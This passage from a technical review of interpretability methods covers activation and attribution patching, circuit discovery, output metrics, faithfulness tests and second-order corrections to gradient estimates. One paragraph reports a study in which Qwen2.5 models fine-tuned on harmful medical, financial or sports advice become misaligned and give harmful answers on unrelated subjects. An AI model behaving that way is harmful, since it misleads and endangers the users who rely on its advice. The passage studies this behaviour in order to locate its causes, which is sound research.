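An analyst can patch a component at one token position or at all of them. Patching a head at all positions detects its effect wherever it acts, but doesn't show at which position. Automated circuit searches usually lose this information too, because they sum each edge's scores over all positions before ranking the edges.

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two problems with this sum. Scores with opposite signs can cancel out, and an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Both happen in this made-up example:

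| Edge | Scores at four positions | Sum | Largest absolute score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, −8, 0, 0 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 10 |

The sum puts B first and A last. The largest absolute score puts C first and B last.

Haklay and colleagues measured both problems on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. For the first problem, they ranked all edges once with a rule that allows cancellation and once with a rule that prevents it. The top 1% of the two lists differed in 17.1% of their edges, compared with 3.9% when they applied one rule to different subsets of the prompts. For the second problem, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. Most of the top edges therefore stayed in the list either way, but changing the rule replaced four to five times as many as changing the prompts did.

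Their alternative scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the connections through which attention heads move information between positions, which the usual method leaves out. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits were as faithful as ordinary ones, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Part of this reduction follows from the definition, since an ordinary circuit includes each of its edges at every position.

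Treating token positions separately is easy when every prompt has the same template. When prompts differ in length, the fifth token of one does not correspond to the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, which divides every prompt into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. The schema is another analytic choice. For the greater-than task, a person split the starting year into its first two and last two digits. A language model asked to write the schema put all four digits in one span, and small circuits found with that schema were less faithful. When Haklay and colleagues told the language model which tokens most affected the output, it split the year as the person had. They acknowledge that schemas have no gold standard. Their method also requires the spans to come in the same order in every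 prompt.

Two prompts can differ in length, so *CRAFT* (2026), a method for tracing errors in medical vision-language models, patches only the tokens near the answer. Its layer curves were most robust with a window of eight tokens and less robust when it patched the full sequence. However, *CRAFT* measures robustness as agreement with the consensus of the small windows, so the measure favours small windows.

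### How the metric moves the location

To check Meng and colleagues' claim that models recall a fact at the last token of its subject, Zhang and Nanda patched windows of five MLP layers at every token position in GPT-2 XL. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total for the last subject token by the total for the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
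|---|---|---|
| Swapping | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With swapping and probability, the last subject token accounts for 81% of the combined effect of these tokens. Its share falls to 55% with swapping and the logit difference. With noise and the logit difference, it is 44%, which is less than the share of the middle tokens. An analyst could cite the 81% figure as evidence that recall happens at the last subject token, or the 44% figure as evidence against it. In GPT-J, the last subject token also carried more weight with probability than with the logit difference.

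A likely cause is that probability isn't linear in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point (from 0.16% to 1.2%) or by 40 (from 13% to 52%). Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 1%, and restoring one position adds 4 to its logit while restoring another adds 2. The first raises the probability by about 34 points and the second by 6, so the effect of the first is twice as large in logits but almost six times as large in probability. The logit difference also counts changes to the wrong answer's logit, so the middle tokens may score well partly because restoring them lowers the logit for "Kyoto" rather than raising the one for "Paris".

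The choice of metric can shift the apparent layer in the same way. Heimersheim and Nanda plotted several metrics for a single patching experiment on the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 medium. The correct answer's rank improved sharply near layer 15, where its logit overtook those of the last competing answers. Its probability jumped near layer 17, although the logit difference rose only modestly there. An analyst looking for the layer where the answer emerges could therefore choose either one, depending on the metric.

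The choice of output metric can also remove a position from the results. Zhang and Nanda studied a four-layer model that completes a docstring, the text that describes a Python function and its arguments. They swapped the name of the relevant argument, then patched every head at every position. Using the logit difference, they detected three heads at the argument's name and four at the end of the prompt. With probability, they detected two heads, both at the end, so an analyst who used only probability would miss the heads at the argument's name.

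### Harmful heads

The IOI circuit includes two heads that lower the right name's score. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run should lower that score, but a probability can't fall below zero. After Zhang and Nanda swapped the second "John", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so patching could lower it by at most 0.03 on average.

With a mean effect of 0.003 and a standard deviation of 0.015, a harmful head could pass their two-standard-deviation threshold only with an effect of

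$$0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027$$

or lower. It therefore had to cut the probability from 0.03 to 0.003 or less. One of the two harmful heads scored −0.022 and went undetected. The logit difference has no such floor and detected both.

Noise left the right answer with a probability of 0.13, which gave harmful heads more room to lower it, and probability detected both. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the right answer's probability fell to 0.0005. Probability detected neither harmful head in that case, while the logit difference could still detect them. The floor at zero should matter less in noising, which starts from the clean prompt, where the right answer's average probability is 0.48 and removing a harmful head raises it.

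### KL divergence and other metrics

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's entire output with that of the clean run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and P is the output of the corrupted or patched run. KL divergence is zero when the two outputs are identical. The analyst doesn't have to name a right or a wrong token, so the metric suits behaviours without a single correct answer. It grows when the output moves away from the clean one in any direction, so leaving out the harmful heads can't improve a circuit's score. But it also picks up changes in the output that are unrelated to the behaviour under study.

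Zhang and Nanda detected these numbers of heads in GPT-2 small, always with swapping as the corruption:

| Task | Logit difference | Probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, second "John" altered | 5 helpful, 2 harmful | 5 helpful, 1 harmful | 5 helpful, 2 harmful |
| IOI, opening names altered | 3 helpful, 2 harmful | 1 helpful | 3 helpful |
| Greater-than | 5 helpful | 3 helpful | 4 helpful, 1 harmful |

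KL divergence identified the same heads as the logit difference in the first row but missed both harmful heads in the second. Makou and colleagues note that no combination of corruption and metric recovers the whole IOI circuit.

KL divergence also causes numerical problems. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports infinite values for Pythia-160M, because some tiny probabilities round to exactly zero. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) measured rounding errors in the scores of individual edges, mainly scores below about one millionth. These errors changed which weak edges passed a cutoff but had little effect on the order of the strongest ones. These problems don't seem to overturn broad conclusions. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, KL divergence led to the same qualitative conclusions as differences in logits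 or probabilities.

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, as do Heimersheim and Nanda, but it can give a positive score to a patch that restores no information. In a corrupted run, the model usually favours the wrong answer. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, and a patch breaks the model so that it no longer prefers either answer. The logit difference rises to 0, and the patch scores 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately to catch this.

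Some behaviours can't be measured by a single output token. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three versions of a Qwen2.5 model trained on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Such training can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. As a metric, they used how closely the model's activations at layer 23 pointed in a direction that separates harmful answers from acceptable ones.

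Measuring the metric at layer 23 limits which heads the analyst can find, because heads in later layers can't affect it. Haseeb and Tahir ranked only the heads in layers before 23. They chose layer 23 because the trained and original models differed most there for two of the three versions. For the sports version, the difference was slightly larger at layer 35 (0.0732, against 0.0731 at layer 23). Choosing layer 35 would have made twelve more layers of heads eligible.

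They then tested how the five highest-ranked heads of each version affected a separate measure, the share of harmful answers the model wrote. Replacing these heads' output with the original model's reduced the share from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial version and from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical one. When they replaced the output of random heads in the same layers instead, the shares were 55.3% and 33.5%. The test used only nine prompts, but it shows that the heads affect behaviour beyond the metric used to select them.

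### Faithfulness scores

An analyst testing a finished circuit again chooses the unit, the positions and the metric. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its mean, and kept the circuit's heads active only at specified token positions. In 2024, Miller and colleagues retested the circuit with different settings.

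| Change to the test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% at the specified positions |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of the mean | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the specified token positions | Lower |
| Use more prompts to compute the mean | Higher |
| Test sentences in which the repeated name comes first, instead of second | Higher |

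Some versions of the test gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Miller and colleagues argue that such scores would have made the original researchers, Wang and colleagues, much less confident and might have led them to include different edges. Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, and the version of the test that best matches this hypothesis gave a median score well over 100%.

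A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when the circuit leaves out components that reduce this preference. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 348% for a circuit that handles one kind of ambiguous sentence, likely because the circuit is missing harmful features. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem, because a circuit with half the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can look complete.

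Scores also vary between prompts. Under a single fixed test, scores for the middle half of the IOI prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because it overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others.

The choice of replacement value can greatly change a circuit's score, as it does for a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. If an analyst replaces everything with its mean, the model guesses and gets about 33% right. If the replacements come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, they carry a wrong answer, and accuracy falls to 0%. The circuit itself also got 0% with these replacements but did much better with the mean. Miller and colleagues point out that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where recall happens rather than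 the whole circuit.

Nobody knows the true circuit for most models, so Miller and colleagues also used tiny transformers compiled from written instructions, whose algorithms are known. One of them computes what share of the letters so far are "x". One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every prompt of the same length. If the analyst replaces activations with zero, this information disappears, so the circuit must include the edge. Replacing them with activations from another prompt preserves the information, so the edge is unnecessary.

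Earlier researchers had tested three search methods that patched from another prompt, or approximated doing so, against the first circuit, which they treated as the ground truth. All three appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues tested versions of these methods against the second circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

In the compiled model, both circuits are correct for their own question, and the researchers can predict how they will differ. This is strong evidence that the replacement value can be part of the question. The same isn't true of every choice in the table. For example, the number of prompts used to compute a mean affects only its accuracy, so a larger sample is better. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges by replacing edges, and testing a circuit that specifies token positions at those positions. For other settings, they think there is often no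 clearly correct choice.

### What a localised layer predicts

Faithfulness tests use the same kind of intervention as the search that found the circuit. A more independent test checks whether the location predicts the result of a different kind of intervention. For example, if a model stores a fact in a certain layer, editing that layer's weights should be a good way to change the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly. For each fact, they added noise to the subject and measured the effect of restoring windows of five MLP layers. They then used ROME, which alters the weights of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer, and repeated the edit at several layers.

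The patching effects barely predicted where editing would work. The choice of edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the patching effect for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. The correlation between patching effect and editing success was close to zero at most layers. At layer 6, where such edits are usually made, it was −0.13, meaning that facts with stronger patching effects were slightly harder to change. The results were the same with other window sizes and in a second model, GPT-2 XL.

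ROME worked so well that there was little variation in edit success for patching effects to predict. It achieved an average of 99% of the possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variance in edit success (58.5% on average), and patching effects still added at most 3.2 percentage points. These gains were largest when the edit had to work on the same noisy prompts used for patching.

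Hase and colleagues don't conclude that the patching results are wrong. Patching shows where information about a fact is present during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can override it. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh what others contribute. Hase and colleagues write that "[m]any layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

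In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tested whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located in a model. Earlier work had selected 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B because simple classifiers could best tell true answers from false ones using their activations. A simple edit to these heads made the model more truthful, and the same edit to 16 random heads did much less, which seemed to be good evidence for the location. When Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both came close to retraining all the heads. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were as effective on their own.

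A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. The same finding limits the 2023 result as evidence against patching, because if edits work in many places, their success can't confirm or rule out a location.

In newer models too, the layers where a failure is most visible can differ from those where it is easiest to repair. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) examined failures caused by perturbing a prompt. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, restoring clean activations worked best in early layers, although the signs of failure became clear only in late ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, restoring layers in the first third of the model repaired 73.1% of the failures, compared with 42.3% for the last third.

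*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the layers that patching identified, but didn't match them exactly. The paper chose which layers to edit by testing edits at different layers.

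## Replacing an intervention with a gradient

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so an analyst can patch them one at a time. Larger models have far too many parts for that. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a 2022 language model from DeepMind, for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens. Exact patching would take a separate run for each. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, used activation patching to look for circuits that balance brackets in code. Their seven models were smaller, with up to 7 billion parameters, but they still patched only the attention heads because including the neurons would have taken too much computation. Attribution patching avoids a separate run for each patch by estimating the patch's effect from a gradient.

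### The Taylor estimate

Suppose a component has activation a in one run and a patch would change it by δ. If nothing else about the run's input changes, the output metric is a function M of this one activation. A Taylor expansion splits the effect of the patch into three terms:

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta \;+\; \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta \;+\; \Phi(\delta)$$

Here ∇M(a) is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes, and Φ(δ) is the remainder. The left side is the result of activation patching. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. If a head outputs two numbers with gradients of 2 and −1, and the patch changes them by 0.5 and 0.3, the estimate is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7.

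One forward pass on each of the two prompts gives a and δ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient, leaving only multiplication and addition. Nanda counts a backward pass as about two forward passes, so attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so activation patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times as many.

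Because the estimate is linear, the score for a layer's attention is exactly the sum of its heads' scores. This makes scores easy to break down, but it also means the method can't detect an effect that appears only when two heads in the layer change together.

### Which run supplies the gradient

The first term can differ greatly from the whole effect, as the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), shows. Suppose its input is 6 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Its output then falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a change of 0.498. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so a gradient from the clean run gives an estimate of 0.015. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so a gradient from the corrupted run gives 1.5. The second estimate is about 100 times the first, although both use the same prompts and metric.

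The analyst therefore has to choose the run in which to take the gradient, and the choice depends on the direction of patching. Kramár and colleagues estimate the effects of noising, which alters the clean run, so they take the gradient in that run. Nanda estimates the effects of denoising and takes the gradient in the corrupted run. With exact patching, the direction wouldn't matter for this sigmoid, because the change is 0.498 either way.

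An estimate of 1.5 puts the component near the top of the list, where an analyst who patches it exactly will soon find the mistake, but an estimate of 0.015 puts it near the bottom, where nobody is likely to check. Nanda therefore considers false negatives (important components with low scores) much more harmful than false positives.

Averaging the gradient over the whole path from a to a + δ removes the error:

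$$M(a+\delta)-M(a) = \int_0^1 \nabla M(a+t\delta)\cdot\delta \; dt$$

This is the integrated gradients formula, with the activation from one run as the baseline. For the sigmoid, using the slope at the midpoint x = 3 gives 0.271, and using the average slope at five evenly spaced points (0.6, 1.8, 3, 4.2 and 5.4) gives 0.498.

EAP-IG borrows this idea but moves the whole input from one prompt to the other, so all components change at once instead of each having its own path. In the earlier example of a shop that sells 3 items at $2 each, setting either price or sales to zero lowers revenue by $6. Averaging the gradient while only one of them changes gives this exact effect, but when both change together, each gets a score of $3. Zhang and Wang (2026) make the general point in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that EAP-IG mixes the interactions between components into each score. Using more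 points along the path would not bring its scores closer to the exact effects of single patches.

The joint path takes much less compute. With 10 points, it needs 10 forward and backward passes per prompt, however many components the model has. Separate paths for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B need 10,240 passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task. EAP-IG can still be useful for finding circuits, since an analyst testing a circuit replaces many components together. Hanna and colleagues found that it gave more faithful circuits than plain EAP.

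### Two ways to miss an important component

Kramár and colleagues studied the false negatives of attribution patching in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They traced many of these false negatives to two causes, and their modified method, AtP\*, includes a fix for each.

One cause is saturated attention. An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token it can attend to, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. If only one key changes, the softmax reduces to a sigmoid. A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token is therefore on a flat part of the curve, like the sigmoid at x = 6. Patching the query or the key might move the attention elsewhere, but the gradient is so small that attribution patching estimates almost no effect. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about cities and countries, many of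 the queries and keys that attribution patching ranked far too low had large changes in attention weight.

The fix is to recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and to use a gradient only for the steps after them. In the sigmoid example, this gives the change of 0.498 directly, and only the effect of the attention weight on the output is approximated. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On the city prompt, it accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

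The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues propose GradDrop for this problem. The analyst runs the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. The sum is divided by one less than the number of layers, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1.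 The score is (10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 1. The match with the true effect is a coincidence, as GradDrop aims only to keep such a component's score from falling close to zero.

GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst-ranked neurons on the city prompt, but the evidence that cancellation was the reason is incomplete. For two of the three highlighted neurons, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so a balance between direct and indirect effects can't explain it. GradDrop helps less when the analyst averages over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't on another.

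### The second-order term

Zhang and Wang try to measure the error instead of avoiding particular causes of it. They add the second term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ. A second backward pass computes the product Hδ without building the full matrix H, which would be enormous. On Pythia-410M, the extra term raised the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

The second term also supplies a reliability score, the size of the correction relative to the original estimate:

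$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\,\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta|}$$

A score near 0 suggests the gradient changes little over the patch. A score of 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate, so it could double the estimate or reduce it to zero. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These flags included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but 64% of the flags were false alarms.

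When δ is large, a single correction may not be enough. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the patch into several smaller steps and calculate the first and second terms afresh at the start of each. In theory, the maximum error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. For the sigmoid, starting from the clean run, the results are:

| Method | Estimated size of the change |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 0.015 |
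| One second-order step | 0.059 |
| Five second-order steps | 0.488 |
| Exact patching | 0.498 |

The reliability score is about 3 at 6, which is a clear warning. At 0, the estimate of 1.5 is three times too large, but the score gives no warning. The sigmoid's second derivative is zero there, so the score is 0 and the correction changes nothing. The score describes how the gradient changes at the starting point and can miss changes further along the path.

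### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with exact patching on 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, they averaged the absolute errors of the estimates and divided by the range of the true effects. The table shows nine of the combinations. The last column gives results for a method that averages gradients over a separate path for each head, which required too much compute for the largest models.

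| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Path average, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | – |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| GPT-2, greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 32.98% |
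| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.57% | 35.79% | 32.06% | 31.95% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | – |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.82% | 56.97% | 56.93% | – |

On indirect object identification, five steps removed more than 80% of the error in GPT-2 and a similar share in Qwen2.5 and Llama. On factual recall, the correction removed much less. In Llama, for example, the error fell only from 53.19% to 48.69%, so the estimates for the most important components were still off by about half the full range.

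A correction can also increase the error. In Pythia-410M, the name swap changed the activations so much that a single second-order step overshot and more than doubled the error. Using five steps avoided this increase but was only slightly more accurate than plain attribution patching.

For a single head, a path average should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows, but in Pythia-410M on IOI its error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. Zhang and Wang treat the path average as the limit of achievable accuracy but don't explain why its error stays so far from zero. The gradient may change too sharply for 35 points to capture, or the path average and the exact patch may differ for a reason unrelated to the approximation. In the second case, the high error figures for facts could also overstate how badly the gradient performs.

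The kind of corruption may also matter. The factual prompts in this comparison had a random token in the third position, which often makes the sentence odd. When Zhang and Wang instead swapped one landmark for another, a single second-order step cut the average error over all heads by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M. These averages include many unimportant heads, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

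A large error matters most when it changes which components an analyst reports. In GPT-2 small on IOI, head 11 in layer 4 has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of all 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th. An analyst who kept the top 26 heads, the number in the manual IOI circuit, would miss it. One second-order step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, and the reliability score of 1.32 would have flagged the head for checking.

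This was an exception on that task, where attribution patching found 25 of the true top 26 heads. It did worse on the greater-than task, where it found 70% of the top 5 heads in GPT-2 and only 49% of the top 20. Five second-order steps raised these shares to 83% and 54%. The correction hardly changed the overall ranking of heads on either task, so it mostly helped with heads near the cutoff.

### Where the error comes from

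Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises downstream of the patched component, and that earlier repairs such as AtP\* are therefore incomplete. The two papers mostly examined different activations, so this conflicts less with the account of saturated attention than it seems to. Kramár and colleagues scored queries and keys, which feed straight into the softmax, whereas Zhang and Wang scored the outputs of heads, which come after it. A head's own softmax therefore can't cause the error that Zhang and Wang measured.

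In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, however, most of the error in attribution patching at an MLP neuron's input comes from the neuron's own nonlinear function. This function is fixed, so patching the neuron just before it has the same exact effect as patching just after it. Yet the median error of attribution patching in Pythia-410M was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. Everything later in the network is the same in both cases, so the extra error must come from the function.

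Zhang and Wang also tested a correction based only on the curvature of that function, which gave errors above 750%. But their formula, ½f″(z)δ², leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects the metric, so a neuron with almost no effect can still get a large correction if its function is sharply curved. This omission probably explains some of the failure, so the test is weak evidence against local corrections in general.

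Their comparison with AtP\* is also hard to interpret because they had to rebuild the method from its description. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation moves into a different region, whereas the original blocks gradients at each layer in turn. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, their version of AtP\* lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, and the second-order correction lowered it to 1.0%. The 2.9% figure may not reflect how well the original AtP\* would have done.

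Whether to score neurons before or after their activation function is one of the few analytic choices with a clearly right answer, and that answer doesn't depend on this dispute. Scoring them after the activation function estimates the same quantity much more accurately.

The size of the unit also affects accuracy. Nanda compared attribution patching with exact patching on IOI in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. One reason is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each component reads it. Suppose the stream is (1, 0), the patch replaces it with (0, 1), and the metric is the second number minus the first after rescaling. The metric rises from −1 to 1, a change of 2. But a small change to the first number alone only changes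 the original vector's length, which the rescaling undoes, so the gradient for that number is zero. The estimate therefore includes the rise in the second number but leaves out the fall in the first, giving 1.

This affects small patches less, because a single head usually changes only a small part of the stream. Nanda suggests treating the rescaling factor as a constant, which would give the right answer in this example. Kramár and colleagues expect this to help with large units but didn't test it fully. They recommend exact patching for whole layers.

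### Changing the backward pass

Like attribution patching, GIM and RelP take little compute, but they change the rules for the backward pass. RelP, by Jafari and colleagues, replaces the gradients with propagation coefficients, which follow different rules for passing credit back through each layer. Zhang and Wang report that RelP gives more faithful circuits, but they left it out of their comparison because it scores different units.

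GIM, by Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass back through softmax and normalisation. When the attention score for one token falls, softmax shifts weight to other tokens, which can make up for the loss. An ordinary gradient includes this compensation, so it can make the original token look unimportant. GIM removes this part of the gradient.

In the comparison by Zhang and Wang, GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2, it raised the error from 18.07% to 54.71%. But in the 20-prompt test on Pythia-410M, it lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. Zhang and Wang add that GIM is designed to produce faithful circuits of edges, so a poor match with single-head patching doesn't show that it fails at that task.

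A gap between an estimate and the exact effect is therefore not always a mistake. Nanda makes a similar point about backup heads. A linear estimate is likely to miss their compensation and give a patched name mover a high score, even if exact patching shows almost no effect. That score is wrong as a prediction of the patch's result, but it is still useful for finding heads that do the job in an ordinary run.

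### Learning the error from a few exact patches

Another way to improve the estimates is to measure some errors and assume that the others are similar. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, do this with a method called Guided-AP. For a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every component with attribution patching.
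2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch a few from each group exactly.
3. Find the median error in this sample.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median error to every estimate that remains unchecked.

The method works if most errors on a prompt have the same sign. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer, with 256 exact patches per layer. The average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates. The reductions were 11% to 24% on Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B.

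The sample in step 2 needs to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the average error on two of the three Gemma tasks was almost twice as high as with no shift. Large estimates tend to have errors unlike those of the other components.

These gains may matter little to an analyst who only wants a list of important components. Both Guided-AP and the simpler strategy found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The correction mainly improved the scores of the many unpatched neurons.

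With many prompts for the same task, an analyst can instead learn each head's typical error from a few prompts and use it to correct the head's average score on the others. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues think selection bias may be responsible for the increase. They had measured heads mainly where the estimates were large, so those errors may not have been typical of other prompts. Even where the correction works, they calculate that it saves more computation than it uses only after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

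### Screening first, then patching

The best argument for attribution patching is that an analyst can use its scores to choose which components to patch exactly. Nanda proposed the method largely to generate hypotheses in this way. Exact patching removes the false positives, so the scores don't have to be accurate as long as they rank the important components near the top.

Kramár and colleagues measured how well this works by counting the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Attribution patching needed far fewer passes than patching components in random order, in fixed blocks or in random subsets, and AtP\* usually improved on it. The screen was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated snippets of text, so its success doesn't seem to depend on matched prompts. The study covered only the Pythia family, and most of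 the tests used a single pair of prompts.

A screen can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also developed a check on the components the analyst didn't patch. The analyst repeatedly patches random subsets of them and compares the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the effect of any component the screen missed. This check assumes that the effects of separate patches roughly add up. If two missed components are redundant, patching either one alone has little effect, and the limit could be too low.

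An analyst can save compute by correcting only the components that the reliability score flags. On IOI in GPT-2, this achieved 97% of the benefit of correcting all components, with 28% of the compute. The analyst could also patch the flagged components exactly, which would avoid overshooting of the kind seen in Pythia-410M.

Gradient scores have also done well at finding whole circuits. Syed and colleagues found that EAP recovered circuits from earlier manual studies better than ACDC, an automated search that removes edges one at a time and measures each effect. ACDC decides on edges in sequence, so an early decision affects later ones, whereas EAP scores every edge in the intact model. This difference may help explain why an approximation did better than a search based on real interventions. The manual circuits are also an imperfect standard, since researchers found them with particular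 prompts, metrics and replacement values.

Better estimates of single effects tend to give better circuits, though not always. Zhang and Wang tested six model-task combinations, and in five of them, circuits from the multi-step correction beat those from EAP and EAP-IG on the MIB benchmark's scores. In the sixth, Gemma-2-2B on IOI, EAP-IG did better on one score and plain EAP on the other.

### What depends on the prompt pair

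All these corrections approximate the same quantity, the effect of patching one activation between two chosen prompts. If a component has the same activation in both prompts, δ is zero, and so are every term of the Taylor expansion and the exact effect. A better approximation therefore can't reveal components whose activations a name swap leaves unchanged.

The same holds when the activation changes but the metric barely changes, as with the S-inhibition heads after an analyst replaces both opening names. A more accurate estimate would still give these heads low scores.

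The prompts and the replacement value also affect the approximation error, since both determine δ. A prompt pair that changes activations only slightly keeps δ small, which favours the linear estimate. In GPT-2 on IOI, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 4.9% when the replacement activations came from another prompt and 13.2% when they were zero. Two corruptions can therefore give different attribution patching scores because they measure different effects or because the method estimates one of them less accurately. Exact patching of the components whose scores disagree can distinguish these explanations. If the exact effects also differ, the disagreement comes from the change of corruption rather than the gradient.

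Even exact measurements of patching one component at a time leave out interactions, so a perfect estimate of noising would still miss both heads in an OR, where either head alone is enough to produce the behavior. Zhang and Wang note that including interactions would add a term for every pair of components, and GPT-2 small has more than 10,000 pairs of heads. An analyst can still test a particular pair by patching both heads in one run.

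## How much conclusions change when several choices vary together

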